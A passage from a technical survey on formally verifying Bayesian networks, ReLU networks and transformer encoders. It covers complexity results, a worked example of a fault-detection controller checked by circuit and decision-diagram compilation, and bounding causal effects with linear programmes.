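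Computing the probability of a violation is #P-hard. Soltanalian doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from the clause construction. Let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The output reaches m/3 exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause, so

$$P(\text{output}\ge m/3)=\frac{\text{number of solutions}}{2^n}$$

For a single clause this probability is 7/8. Anyone who could compute such probabilities exactly could count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula. Continuous inputs don't make the problem easier, because an extra layer can turn a uniform input into 0 or 1 except in a narrow band around 1/2. If the band is narrow enough, its effect on the probability is too small to change the count. Exact probabilities are therefore as hard to compute for neural networks as for Bayesian networks. Sampling can still estimate them with a margin of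 error.

### Transformer encoders

The networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads text of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the encoder, the half of the original transformer design that reads a text. Their encoders accept or reject each text, and the question is whether a given encoder accepts at least one. Verification reduces to questions of this kind. For example, proving that a spam filter never passes a message with certain keywords means showing that no text both contains the keywords and gets through.

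The question is undecidable for idealised encoders with exact arithmetic, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such encoder. Attention lets each position in the text look up other positions, which is enough for an encoder to check whether a text of any length describes a valid solution to a tiling puzzle. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists. The question remains undecidable even if the precision of the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

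The question becomes decidable when numbers are stored in a fixed number of bits, as they are on real computers. But Sälzer and colleagues prove that it can still be NEXPTIME-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and unlike the results for ReLU networks, this conclusion needs no unproved assumption. Limiting the length of the text also makes the question decidable. It is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary (as a row of strokes, one per unit), and NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in binary, where a number can be exponentially larger than its number of digits.

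These results rule out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete. A sound method that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible even when the problem is undecidable.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 solve 3-SAT with n variables in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

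as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly. For a million variables, and with a hidden constant of 1, it would be about 706,000 instead of 1,000,000.

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) makes no Bayesian network or neural network easier to check in practice, because the gains begin only with extremely large formulas. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that with a hidden constant of 2, the general bound beats trying every assignment only beyond about 10³² variables. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that it guarantees a gain only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. According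 to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Most of the results above are unaffected. NP-hardness and coNP-hardness depend on P ≠ NP, and #P-hardness doesn't depend on ETH either. Soltanalian's theorem assumes only that randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. The result about networks with few inputs depends on FPT ≠ W[1]. That assumption has lost the support it had from ETH, which implies it, but nobody has refuted it.

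Some sharper claims did depend on ETH. One is the claim in the title of Kwisthout and colleagues' paper, that bounded treewidth is necessary for efficient inference. They proved that, "unless the ETH fails", no algorithm can handle arbitrary Bayesian networks in time

$$f(G)\cdot \lVert B\rVert^{\,o(w/\log w)},$$

where ‖B‖ is the size of the network, w its treewidth, and f any computable function of its graph G. In other words, the exponent had to grow almost in proportion to the treewidth. ETH has now failed, so this proof no longer supports the bound. Cooper's result still shows that no polynomial-time algorithm works for all networks unless P = NP. Even before the refutation, Kwisthout and colleagues pointed out that some networks of high treewidth might be easy for other structural reasons.

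The other affected claims are about ReLU networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues used ETH to show that enumerating the linear pieces is essentially optimal, in the sense that the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Their argument no longer proves this, though enumeration may still be optimal.

Firbas and Sorge (2026), in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*, used the new algorithms to reach a running time that ETH had excluded for Cluster Editing. This problem asks whether at most k changes to the links of a graph can split it into fully linked groups. They first had to find a way to break the problem into small 3-SAT formulas. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes problems for which no suitable translation into 3-SAT is known. If n objects need about n log n logical variables, the new algorithms give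 no subexponential running time.

The same obstacle probably applies to ReLU networks, though this is an inference. Two successive layers of 50 units have 2,500 weights between them, and a direct translation into logic needs variables for the arithmetic on each weight. Trying every combination of active and inactive units involves only 100 yes/no choices, so a logic algorithm with a slightly better exponent in the much larger number of variables would be no faster.

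The new methods seem to fit Bayesian networks more closely. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm for Boolean tensor networks, which are sums of products of small tables over all assignments of bits. Exact inference in a Bayesian network with yes/no variables and few parents per node has the same form, so it should also take slightly less than exponential time in the number of variables, even at high treewidth. This conclusion is also inferred from the paper's result, and the speedup would again be far too small to be useful.

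### What could replace the hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, which holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. An algorithm that ran in time 2^(L^0.99) would refute it, but the new algorithms are not that fast. Brunner and colleagues show that if a polynomial-time translation turns 3-SAT formulas into instances of another problem, and the instances are roughly the same size as the formulas, the same bound applies to that problem.

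Soltanalian's construction translates a satisfiability formula into a ReLU network with four units per clause. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, this suggests that no complete verifier can check every ReLU network with N units in time 2^(N^0.99). A Bayesian network with one node for each variable and clause, plus a chain of "and" nodes, gives a similar bound for exact inference, with the treewidth in place of N. Both bounds are inferences from published theorems.

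This hypothesis is too coarse to restore the bounds in which the treewidth or the number of inputs appears as an exponent of the size. A better candidate is the k×k Clique Hypothesis, which Stefan Szeider proposed in November 2026. The task is to find k vertices, one from each row, that are all linked to one another in a graph whose vertices are arranged in k rows and k columns. Trying every choice takes time 2^(O(k log k)), and the hypothesis is that no algorithm is substantially faster. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports Szeider's proof that the hypothesis rules out algorithms that run in time f(k) · n^(o(k)) for the ordinary Clique problem.

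That appears to be enough to restore both lost bounds, although neither Molter nor Brunner and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks or neural networks. For ReLU networks, the argument starts from the reduction by Froese, Grillo and colleagues, in which the number of inputs is proportional to k. An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of inputs would therefore solve Clique too quickly.

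For Bayesian networks, the first step is to write Clique as a puzzle that assigns a vertex to each of k variables and requires every two of these vertices to be linked. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) notes that the two problems are essentially equivalent. Kwisthout and colleagues' construction turns this puzzle into a Bayesian network with a treewidth of at most k + 2, so an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than the treewidth would also contradict the hypothesis. Assuming only FPT ≠ W[1], the same construction gives the weaker result that the exponent can't stay constant as the treewidth grows.

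### Recognising the easy cases

The worst cases are hard for all these models, so it is useful in practice to know beforehand whether a particular model is easy. An engineer can often tell this for a Bayesian network from the graph alone, before the probability tables are filled in. The width of any elimination order is quick to compute and gives an upper limit on the computation needed for every later query. The engineer doesn't need the best order, which is hard to find in general. If the limit is too high, the engineer can remove arrows or restrict the tables while still designing the network.

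The computation needed to verify a ReLU network is harder to predict. The numbers of inputs, layers and units also put an upper limit on it, but that limit is astronomical for all but the smallest networks. A more useful number is how many units can switch between active and inactive within the input region. If a quick calculation of bounds shows that only ten can, there are at most 1,024 cases to check. This number depends on the trained weights and the region, so the engineer can't know it before training and has to recompute it for each property. A large number doesn't necessarily mean the problem is hard, because a verifier may settle many cases together. For transformer encoders, the known limits on text length or arithmetic precision make the question decidable, but not easy.

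| Model | Question | Worst-case complexity | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Exact P(x given e) | #P-hard | Low treewidth: time linear in the size of the network |
| Bayesian network | P(x given e) with an absolute error below 1/2 | NP-hard | Low treewidth, or evidence common enough for simulation |
| ReLU network | Does any input in a region violate the property? | NP-complete | Few inputs and few layers together, or few units that can switch |
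| ReLU network | Is the output monotone? | coNP-complete | Few inputs and few layers together |
| ReLU network | Exact probability of a violation | #P-hard | Accepting an estimate from samples |
| Transformer encoder, exact arithmetic | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable | A short limit on length lowers it to NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder, fixed number of bits | Does it accept any text? | Up to NEXPTIME-hard | A short limit on length brings it into NP |

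## Checking a Bayesian network exactly

When a Bayesian network has low treewidth, an engineer can compute its probabilities exactly and often prove properties of its decisions for every possible input. The engineer first chooses an order for eliminating the variables and computes the probabilities, which is enough for a few queries about particular evidence. Compiling the network into a circuit then makes it possible to run many queries quickly. Proving a property for all inputs usually requires a final step, compiling the decision into a decision diagram.

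### Eliminating variables

Suppose the controller's pressure and vibration alarms are sounding and the temperature sensor has not reported yet. To find the probability of a fault, variable elimination first deletes the table entries that contradict the evidence. It then removes the unobserved variables other than the fault, one at a time. For each one, it multiplies together the tables that mention the variable, adds up the entries over that variable's values, and keeps the smaller table that results.

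Here only temperature has to be summed out. Its entries add up to 1 whether or not there is a fault, so removing it doesn't change the result. The remaining tables give 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054 for a fault and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.027 for no fault. The probability of a fault is 0.054/(0.054 + 0.027), or 2/3.

The order of elimination doesn't affect the answer, but it can enormously affect the time and memory needed to compute it. Suppose a network has one fault and 40 sensors, and we want to know how often a particular sensor fires. If we eliminate the other sensors first, no table covers more than two variables, whereas eliminating the fault first produces a table over all 40 sensors, with 1.1 trillion entries.

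Since the best order is hard to find, programs use rules of thumb. A common one, min-fill, next eliminates the variable whose removal adds the fewest new links between its neighbours. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, used it to estimate the treewidth of several published networks. The estimates were 9 for win95pts, a network of 76 variables that diagnoses printer failures, and 18 for Andes, a network of 223 variables that assesses physics students. With yes/no variables, a width of 18 means tables of at most 524,288 entries, which a laptop can handle.

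Some properties need nothing more than this. Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, define a language for stating them, in which an engineer could write

$$P(\text{pressure}\wedge(\text{temperature}\vee\text{vibration})\mid\text{fault})\ge 0.8$$

The program adds a variable to the network for the compound condition and then runs a standard inference method. Variable elimination gives an exact result. Here the probability is 0.828, so the formula is true. The program can also use sampling, but then the result is only statistical.

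### Compiling the network into a circuit

Variable elimination starts again for every new query. An engineer with many queries can instead record its additions and multiplications once, as a probabilistic circuit. For the controller, with F for a fault and a bar for "not", the circuit computes

$$\begin{aligned}&0.1\,[F]\,(0.9[p]+0.1[\bar p])(0.8[t]+0.2[\bar t])(0.6[v]+0.4[\bar v])\\ +\;&0.9\,[\bar F]\,(0.1[p]+0.9[\bar p])(0.2[t]+0.8[\bar t])(0.3[v]+0.7[\bar v])\end{aligned}$$

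Each term in square brackets is 1 if the evidence allows the value inside and 0 if it doesn't. When the pressure and vibration alarms sound, [p̄] and [v̄] are 0 and every other bracketed term is 1. The circuit then returns 0.081, the probability that both alarms sound.

A circuit of sums and products can be as hard to query as any other model unless its structure meets certain conditions. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes decomposability and smoothness as the two most important:

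- **Decomposable**: the inputs of each product involve different variables. In the controller's circuit, each factor concerns only the fault or a single sensor.
- **Smooth**: the inputs of each sum involve the same variables. Both lines above mention the fault and all three sensors.
- **Deterministic**: for any complete assignment, at most one input of each sum is above zero. The brackets [F] and [F̄] ensure this for the sum of the two lines.

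A smooth and decomposable circuit gives the probability of any evidence in time linear in the circuit's size (*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, 2025). Decomposability allows a sum over a variable to move inside a product, to the one factor that contains the variable. Smoothness prevents miscounting. For example, if the second line left out temperature, it would count two readings as one. A conditional probability takes two passes, one for the numerator and one for the denominator.

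Determinism also lets us find the most probable complete assignment given some evidence. We replace every sum in the circuit with a maximum and evaluate it again. When the pressure and vibration alarms are sounding, the most probable assignment with a fault has the temperature alarm sounding too, and its probability is 0.0432. The most probable assignment without a fault has the temperature alarm silent, and its probability is 0.0216, so the assignment with a fault is the answer.

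If we drop [F] and [F̄], the circuit describes the sensors alone and is no longer deterministic. Given a pressure alarm, the same method returns 0.0504 for the reading in which only the pressure sensor fires. The true probability is 0.0576. That reading can occur with or without a fault, and the method takes the larger of the two probabilities instead of adding them. In other circuits this error can make the method return the wrong assignment.

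None of these conditions makes it easy to find the most probable values of some variables while summing over the rest. According to *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015), that problem is NP-hard even for yes/no variables in a graph without loops.

Recent work also uses circuits to reason about the outputs of neural networks, and *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) deals with the robustness of such combinations. Suppose a neural network estimates from a raw signal the probability that the machine is vibrating, and someone has proved that small changes to the signal keep this estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Pressure is firing and temperature is silent. The probability of a fault is 0.333 with vibration and 0.125 without, so the combined system gives a fault probability between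 0.25 and 0.292. It therefore keeps the machine running for every such signal.

### Compiling the decision into a diagram

The circuit gives the probability of a fault for each of the eight readings:

| Sensors that fire | Probability of a fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | Keep running |
| Vibration | 0.006 | Keep running |
| Temperature | 0.027 | Keep running |
| Temperature and vibration | 0.090 | Keep running |
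| Pressure | 0.125 | Keep running |
| Pressure and vibration | 0.333 | Shut down |
| Pressure and temperature | 0.696 | Shut down |
| All three | 0.889 | Shut down |

The controller shuts down exactly when the pressure sensor and at least one other sensor fire. A table covering 40 sensors would be too large to write out, but many partial readings lead to the same decision for any given readings of the remaining sensors. Chan and Darwiche's method finds and merges these partial readings without listing every case.

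The calculation uses odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The odds start at 1/9, and the probability threshold of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3/7, or about 0.43. The pressure alarm multiplies the odds by 9 if it fires and divides them by 9 if it doesn't. The temperature alarm does the same with a factor of 4. The vibration alarm multiplies the odds by 2 if it fires and by 4/7 if it doesn't.

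After we read pressure and temperature, only vibration remains. If the odds are now below 0.21, even a vibration alarm can't bring them up to the threshold. If they are 0.75 or more, silence can't bring them below it. Vibration matters only between these values. The four possible readings of pressure and temperature lead to these odds:

| Pressure | Temperature | Odds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
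| Fires | Fires | 4 | Shut down |
| Fires | Silent | 0.25 | Vibration decides |
| Silent | Fires | 0.049 | Keep running |
| Silent | Silent | 0.003 | Keep running |

The last two rows merge, so if the pressure sensor doesn't fire, the other sensors don't affect the result. The finished diagram needs only three tests: pressure, then temperature if the pressure sensor fires, then vibration if the temperature sensor doesn't.

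With k yes/no sensors unread, there are at most 2^k + 1 different continuations, because the odds can fall into only that many intervals. The diagram therefore grows no faster than 2^(n/2) for n sensors, instead of 2^n. Chan and Darwiche conclude that the method can handle up to about 50 features. For 50 yes/no features, their formula gives a maximum of about 101 million nodes.

This method assumes that the features are independent given the class. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extends it to other Bayesian networks. As Shih's thesis explains, the algorithm looks for a hidden variable that separates one block of features from the rest, so that the block affects the remaining decisions only through that variable. It can merge cases between blocks but must go through every combination within a block.

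*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) reports a much faster algorithm that also handles more than two classes. The algorithm arranges the features in a tree instead of a sequence of blocks. After reading some features, it compares the classes for every value of the variables that link those features to the rest. If the same class wins in every case, the unread features can't change the decision, so the algorithm skips them.

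### What the diagram proves about the controller

The controller's first requirement is to shut down whenever two or more sensors fire. To check this, we combine the controller's diagram with one for "at least two sensors fire" and search for a reading that meets this condition but makes the controller keep running. There is exactly one, temperature with vibration, so the controller fails the requirement.

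No threshold satisfies both the rule and the 10% limit on false alarms. The fault probability is 0.090 for temperature with vibration and 0.125 for pressure alone, so any threshold low enough to satisfy the rule also makes the controller shut down for pressure alone. The controller would then stop the machine in at least 15.4% of fault-free cases. The engineer therefore has to change one of the two requirements or improve the sensors.

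Monotonicity holds. For each sensor, we fix its value at 0 and then at 1, and check that every combination of the other sensors' readings that causes a shutdown in the first case also does so in the second. With pressure at 0 there are no shutdowns, so the condition holds for pressure. With temperature at 0, a shutdown requires both pressure and vibration to be 1, and with temperature at 1, it requires only pressure to be 1. The same argument works for vibration.

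To find how often the controller misses a fault, we multiply the probabilities along each path in the diagram that leaves a faulty machine running. The pressure sensor doesn't fire with probability 0.1, and the machine keeps running. With probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, the pressure sensor fires but the other two don't, and the machine also keeps running. Adding the two probabilities shows that the controller misses 17.2% of faults, which is within the 20% limit. The same method gives a 4.4% chance of a needless shutdown when the machine has no fault. Because faults are rare, about a third of all shutdowns are needless.

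This calculation is simple because the sensors are independent given the state of the machine. In other networks, the engineer has to combine the diagram with the probabilistic circuit, which is efficient only if both split the variables in compatible ways.

The diagram can also be used to find a weakness that none of the requirements covers. Shih defines the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features that must change to reverse it, and computes it in time linear in the size of the diagram. Every decision by the controller to shut down has a robustness of 1, because a silent pressure sensor is enough to reverse it.

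### Larger classifiers

Researchers have compiled classifiers with far more features than the controller. In this table, the chess endgame classifier is Chan and Darwiche's largest example by number of features, and the other results come from Shih's thesis.

| Classifier | Features | Largest block | Nodes in the diagram | Time to compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 36 | 1 | 59,905 | Under 5 seconds |
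| win95pts (seven classifiers) | 16 | 13–15 | 31–890 | 5–21 seconds |
| Andes (four classifiers) | 24 | 18–19 | 47–5,454 | 3.3–7.6 hours |
| emdec6g, with 27 features | 27 | 10 | 122 | 11 seconds |
| emdec6g, with 30 features | 30 | 21 | 4,154 | 41 minutes |
| tcc4e | 38 | 26 | 22,508 | 25 hours |

The diagrams are small, but they can take a long time to produce, and that time depends more on the largest block than on the number of features. The two versions of emdec6g differ by only three features, yet one takes over 200 times as long as the other.

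Once a diagram exists, its properties are quick to check. Shih proved that one Andes classifier, which classifies students by whether they can solve kinematics problems, is monotone, meaning that further correct steps never turn a pass into a fail. For a classifier in win95pts, three observations guarantee the diagnosis "printer offline", whatever the values of the other 13 features.

Shih and colleagues compiled two naive Bayes classifiers, networks in which the class is the only parent of every feature. One, an example for university admissions with four features, is monotone. The other, which predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, has a diagram of 630 nodes and is not monotone. A "yes" vote can point to either party depending on the issue, so the lack of monotonicity isn't necessarily a fault.

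Stepka and colleagues then translate the diagram into a logical formula and add the negation of the property, as in a VNN-LIB file. They give the result to a SAT solver, which searches for an assignment that makes the formula true. For alarm, a network of 37 variables, compilation took 220 seconds and the average query took 6.6 seconds. For win95pts, compilation took 280 seconds and the average query took 3.4 seconds.

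They also trained ten networks on 10,000 credit records and checked each against 11 expert rules that describe applicants who should receive a positive rating. Five networks broke every rule, and the best one satisfied seven. Test accuracy hardly reflected these differences, staying between 68% and 72% for all ten.

A second check tested whether the rating was monotone in an applicant's assets, for one type of applicant with no debt and an excellent payment history. Seven networks passed, but the one that satisfied the most rules was among the three that failed. The two checks test different things, so a network that refused everyone would pass the second but break all 11 rules.

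### When the probability tables are uncertain

All these proofs take the probability tables as given, but their numbers often come from limited data or an expert's judgement. Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a number can change before a decision changes.

Chan and Darwiche derive the exact range for the prior probability from two readings, the one with the lowest odds that triggers a shutdown and the one with the highest odds that does not. In the controller, these are pressure with vibration, at odds of 1/2, and pressure alone, at 1/7. Changing the prior multiplies the odds of every reading by the same factor. Pressure with vibration still triggers a shutdown if this factor is at least (3/7)/(1/2) = 6/7, and pressure alone stays below the threshold odds of 3/7 if the factor is less than (3/7)/(1/7) = 3. The prior odds are 1/9, so all eight decisions stay the same for any prior from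 about 8.7% up to, but not including, 25%.

The estimate of 10% is therefore uncomfortably close to the lower limit. A similar calculation gives a range of about 7% to 35% for the vibration sensor's false-alarm rate, which is currently 30%.

Software can automate these checks. BayesL lets an engineer change a table entry inside a query without editing the network. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2023) presents tools for examining a network's assumptions and parameters.

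Varying one number at a time can be misleading. A prior of 9% changes no decision on its own, and neither does a false-alarm rate of 33%. With both, the probability of a fault given pressure with vibration falls to 0.288, so the controller should keep the machine running.

A credal network addresses this by replacing single numbers with sets, often intervals, and computing the lowest and highest probability that any permitted combination can give. Suppose the prior lies between 5% and 15% and the false-alarm rate of the vibration sensor between 25% and 35%. Here each result only rises or only falls as one of these numbers increases, so we only need to check the four combinations of extreme values:

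| Sensors that fire | Lowest probability of a fault | Highest probability of a fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and vibration | 0.039 | 0.158 | Keep running |
| Pressure | 0.059 | 0.196 | Keep running |
| Pressure and vibration | 0.169 | 0.488 | Undecided |
| Pressure and temperature | 0.503 | 0.796 | Shut down |

The other four readings are also settled, so only pressure with vibration remains undecided. Whichever way it is decided, the controller is monotone and breaks the rule about two sensors, so both properties are proved for every permitted table.

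If the engineer keeps the original decision rule instead of recomputing it, the rate of missed faults stays at 17.2%, because that rate doesn't depend on either uncertain number. The rate of needless shutdowns lies between 4.0% and 4.8%.

Credal networks are harder to compute with than ordinary Bayesian networks. Just 30 uncertain numbers have about a billion combinations of extreme values, and finding the exact bounds can be NP-hard even at low treewidth. A method that returns wider bounds is still sound, but it leaves more decisions unsettled.

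Intervals also don't help if the graph is wrong. Suppose all three sensors share a power supply that is dead 5% of the time, and the network leaves this out. The controller then misses 21.3% of faults, which exceeds the 20% limit, even though every number in the original tables may be correct when the sensors have power.

### When exact checking fails

The most basic obstacle is high treewidth. At width 30, a table for yes/no variables can have 2.1 billion entries and take up 17 gigabytes. At width 40, it needs about 18 terabytes. If the network's tables contain many zeros or repeated values, the compiled circuit can be much smaller than this, so compiling may still be worth trying.

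The diagram can also become too large even when each probability is easy to compute. A classifier with 100 independent sensors has treewidth 1, but Chan and Darwiche's upper bound on the size of its diagram is about 3 × 10¹⁵ nodes. The method saves space by merging partial readings that lead to the same later decisions. It can merge few of them if the sensors have many different weights and the threshold lies close to many of the possible totals.

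*Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) shows that diagrams of polynomial size can approximate Bayesian network classifiers of bounded treewidth. But a property that holds for every input to the approximate diagram may fail for the original classifier on inputs where the two disagree.

Engineers often use approximate inference when exact methods take too long, but the guarantee then becomes weaker or disappears. Sampling gives a statistical bound, which can require many samples when the probability is near a threshold. For pressure with vibration, the true probability of a fault is 0.333 and the threshold is 0.3. A margin of error equal to that gap, at 95% confidence, requires about 770 simulated cases with this reading. Only 3.2% of cases have it, so we have to simulate about 24,000 in total.

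Variational methods replace the distribution with a simpler one and optimise it. The standard version gives a lower bound on the probability of the evidence, but a conditional probability is a ratio, and lower bounds on its parts don't bound the ratio in either direction. For the same reading, the exact joint probabilities are 0.0108 with a fault and 0.0216 without, so the fault probability is 0.33. Lower bounds of 0.0080 and 0.0210 are both valid, but using them as estimates gives 0.28 and the wrong decision. To certify the shutdown, an engineer would also need an upper bound on the joint probability without a fault.

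Loopy message passing repeatedly passes summaries of the evidence between neighbouring variables until the summaries stop changing. The resulting probabilities are exact if the graph is a tree. In a graph with loops, the same evidence can return to a variable by another route and be counted twice. The summaries may then never settle, and even if they do, there is in general no bound on the error in the probabilities.

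Approximation is no more reliable for finding the most probable explanation of the evidence. Kwisthout notes that typical algorithms either approach the best answer given unlimited time or find it with high probability, but don't bound how far off a particular answer is. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the correct value of even one variable in that explanation. Randomised methods can still do well when one explanation is much more probable than all the others, sometimes even at high treewidth.

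## Bounding the effects of actions with a causal model

A Bayesian network can give the probability of a fault when an alarm sounds, but not the probability of harm if an operator responds by changing the machine. That requires a causal model, whose arrows specify which variables an action can affect. The analyst first draws the graph, then checks whether the graph and the available data determine the action's effect, a step called identification. If they do, the analyst computes the effect, and otherwise computes a range that must contain it.

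### Computing an effect from records

Suppose a machine develops faults, half of them severe. Operators can respond by reducing the load on the machine, and they do so more often when the fault is severe:

| Fault | Operators reduce the load | Harm with reduced load | Harm with full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| Mild | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Reducing the load halves the risk of harm for both severe and mild faults. It looks dangerous in the overall records, where harm follows 18.5% of faults when operators reduce the load and 13% when they don't. These figures mislead because 90% of the faults with a reduced load were severe, compared with 10% of the others.

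The graph has arrows from severity to load, from severity to harm and from load to harm. A rule that operators must always reduce the load deletes the arrow from severity to load. Severe faults then make up half of the cases with a reduced load:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid do(\text{reduce}))=\sum_s P(\text{harm}\mid \text{reduce},s)\,P(s)=0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.05=0.125$$

The observed 18.5% is an average of the same two harm rates, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. If operators never reduced the load, harm would follow 25% of faults. Suppose we want to prove that harm follows at most 15% of faults. Always reducing the load meets this limit and never reducing it does not, but the observed rates alone would lead us to conclude the opposite.

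This calculation is called adjustment for a common cause. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the error is in the opposite direction. Of the patients who take a drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, but 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did.

Adjustment requires that severity was recorded and that no unrecorded factor affects both the operators' choice of action and the harm. Operators must also have tried both actions on both types of fault. If they had reduced the load for every severe fault, there would be no data on how often severe faults cause harm at full load. The overall harm rate at full load could then be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

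An analyst can sometimes compute an effect even when a common cause is unrecorded. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, use the standard example of smoking (x) and cancer (y). Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs (z), and that a person's genes may affect both smoking and cancer but don't affect tar directly. Then

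$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',z)\,P(x')$$

The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, adjusted for smoking. The formula uses only observed probabilities, and genes don't appear in it. The formula probably wouldn't work for the machine, because a severe fault is likely to affect whatever lies between load and harm, such as temperature.

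Instead of deriving such formulas by hand, analysts can use the methods in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008). These methods are complete, meaning that if they find no formula for a graph, none exists.

### When severity is unrecorded

Suppose the plant never recorded severity. Its records then contain only four numbers, each a share of all faults:

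| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduced | 9.25% | 40.75% |
| Full load | 6.5% | 43.5% |

The data limit the effect of always reducing the load, even though no formula gives it. We know the outcome of a reduced load only for the half of the faults where operators reduced it. The overall rate of harm would be 9.25% if reducing the load would have prevented all harm in the other half, and 59.25% if harm would have followed every time. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) credits these "natural bounds" to James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990.

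The width of the range equals the probability that operators did something else, which is 50 percentage points here. More records of the same kind can't narrow it. If operators had reduced the load for only 1% of faults, the range would be 99 points wide, so the bounds are least useful for actions that operators have rarely taken.

By the same argument, the harm rate at full load lies between 6.5% and 56.5%. Always reducing the load could therefore lower the harm rate by up to 47.25 points or raise it by up to 52.75 points, compared with never reducing it. With two possible actions, this range always includes zero, so observational data can't prove that one action is safer than the other without further assumptions.

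In the 1990s Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl turned this reasoning into a linear programme, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Whatever the hidden causes are, each fault belongs to one of four types. Harm follows it never, only at reduced load, only at full load, or always. Let $q_{x,ab}$ be the share of faults for which operators took action x (1 for reducing the load), with a = 1 if harm would follow at full load and b = 1 if harm would follow at reduced load. There are eight such shares, and the programme from Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, becomes

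$$\begin{aligned}\min/\max\;\; & q_{0,01}+q_{0,11}+q_{1,01}+q_{1,11}\\ \text{subject to}\;\; & q_{0,00}+q_{0,01}=0.435,\quad q_{0,10}+q_{0,11}=0.065,\\ & q_{1,00}+q_{1,10}=0.4075,\quad q_{1,01}+q_{1,11}=0.0925,\quad \text{all } q\ge0\end{aligned}$$

The solver returns 0.0925 and 0.5925 again. These bounds are sharp, meaning that for each bound, some causal model fits the records and reaches that value.

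### What narrows the range

The advantage of the linear programme is that an analyst can add assumptions as constraints. This table gives the resulting range for the harm rate if operators always reduce the load. The true rate is 12.5%.

| Added assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25% | 59.25% |
| Reducing the load never causes harm | 9.25% | 15.75% |
| A random reminder affects harm only through the load | 11.4% | 26.4% |
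| Hidden causes change the odds of reduction by at most a factor of 3 | 12.3% | 37.0% |
| Both the factor of 3 and no harm from reduction | 12.3% | 15.75% |
| Hidden causes change the odds of reduction by at most a factor of 2 | 13.9% | 27.8% |

Assuming that reducing the load never causes harm, known as monotone response, sets $q_{0,01}$ and $q_{1,01}$ to zero. More frequent reductions then cannot increase harm, so the new upper limit is the plant's current harm rate. This proves a limit of 20% but not 15%. This result is not evidence that reducing the load is safe, because the analyst has assumed that.

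The reminder is an instrument, a variable that influences the action but has no other link to the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the control panel displays it. Operators behave as before without the reminder, but with it they reduce the load for 95% of severe faults and 75% of mild ones. The range narrows because the outcome of reducing the load is now unobserved for fewer faults.

The limits compare the odds that operators reduced the load across all faults with the same odds for faults that would lead to harm at reduced load, and for faults that would not. In this example, the odds are 2.85 times as high for faults that would lead to harm at reduced load as for all faults, so a limit of 3 is correct but a limit of 2 is too low. With a limit of 2, the programme still has a solution and the solver reports no problem, but the range excludes the true value.

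An experiment also adds a constraint, and *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) studies which experiments to run. The choice matters because some constraints don't narrow the range of interest. If engineers measured the harm rate at full load and found 25%, for example, the range for reduced load would stay at 9.25% to 59.25%, because the new constraint involves none of the unknown shares that determine that range.

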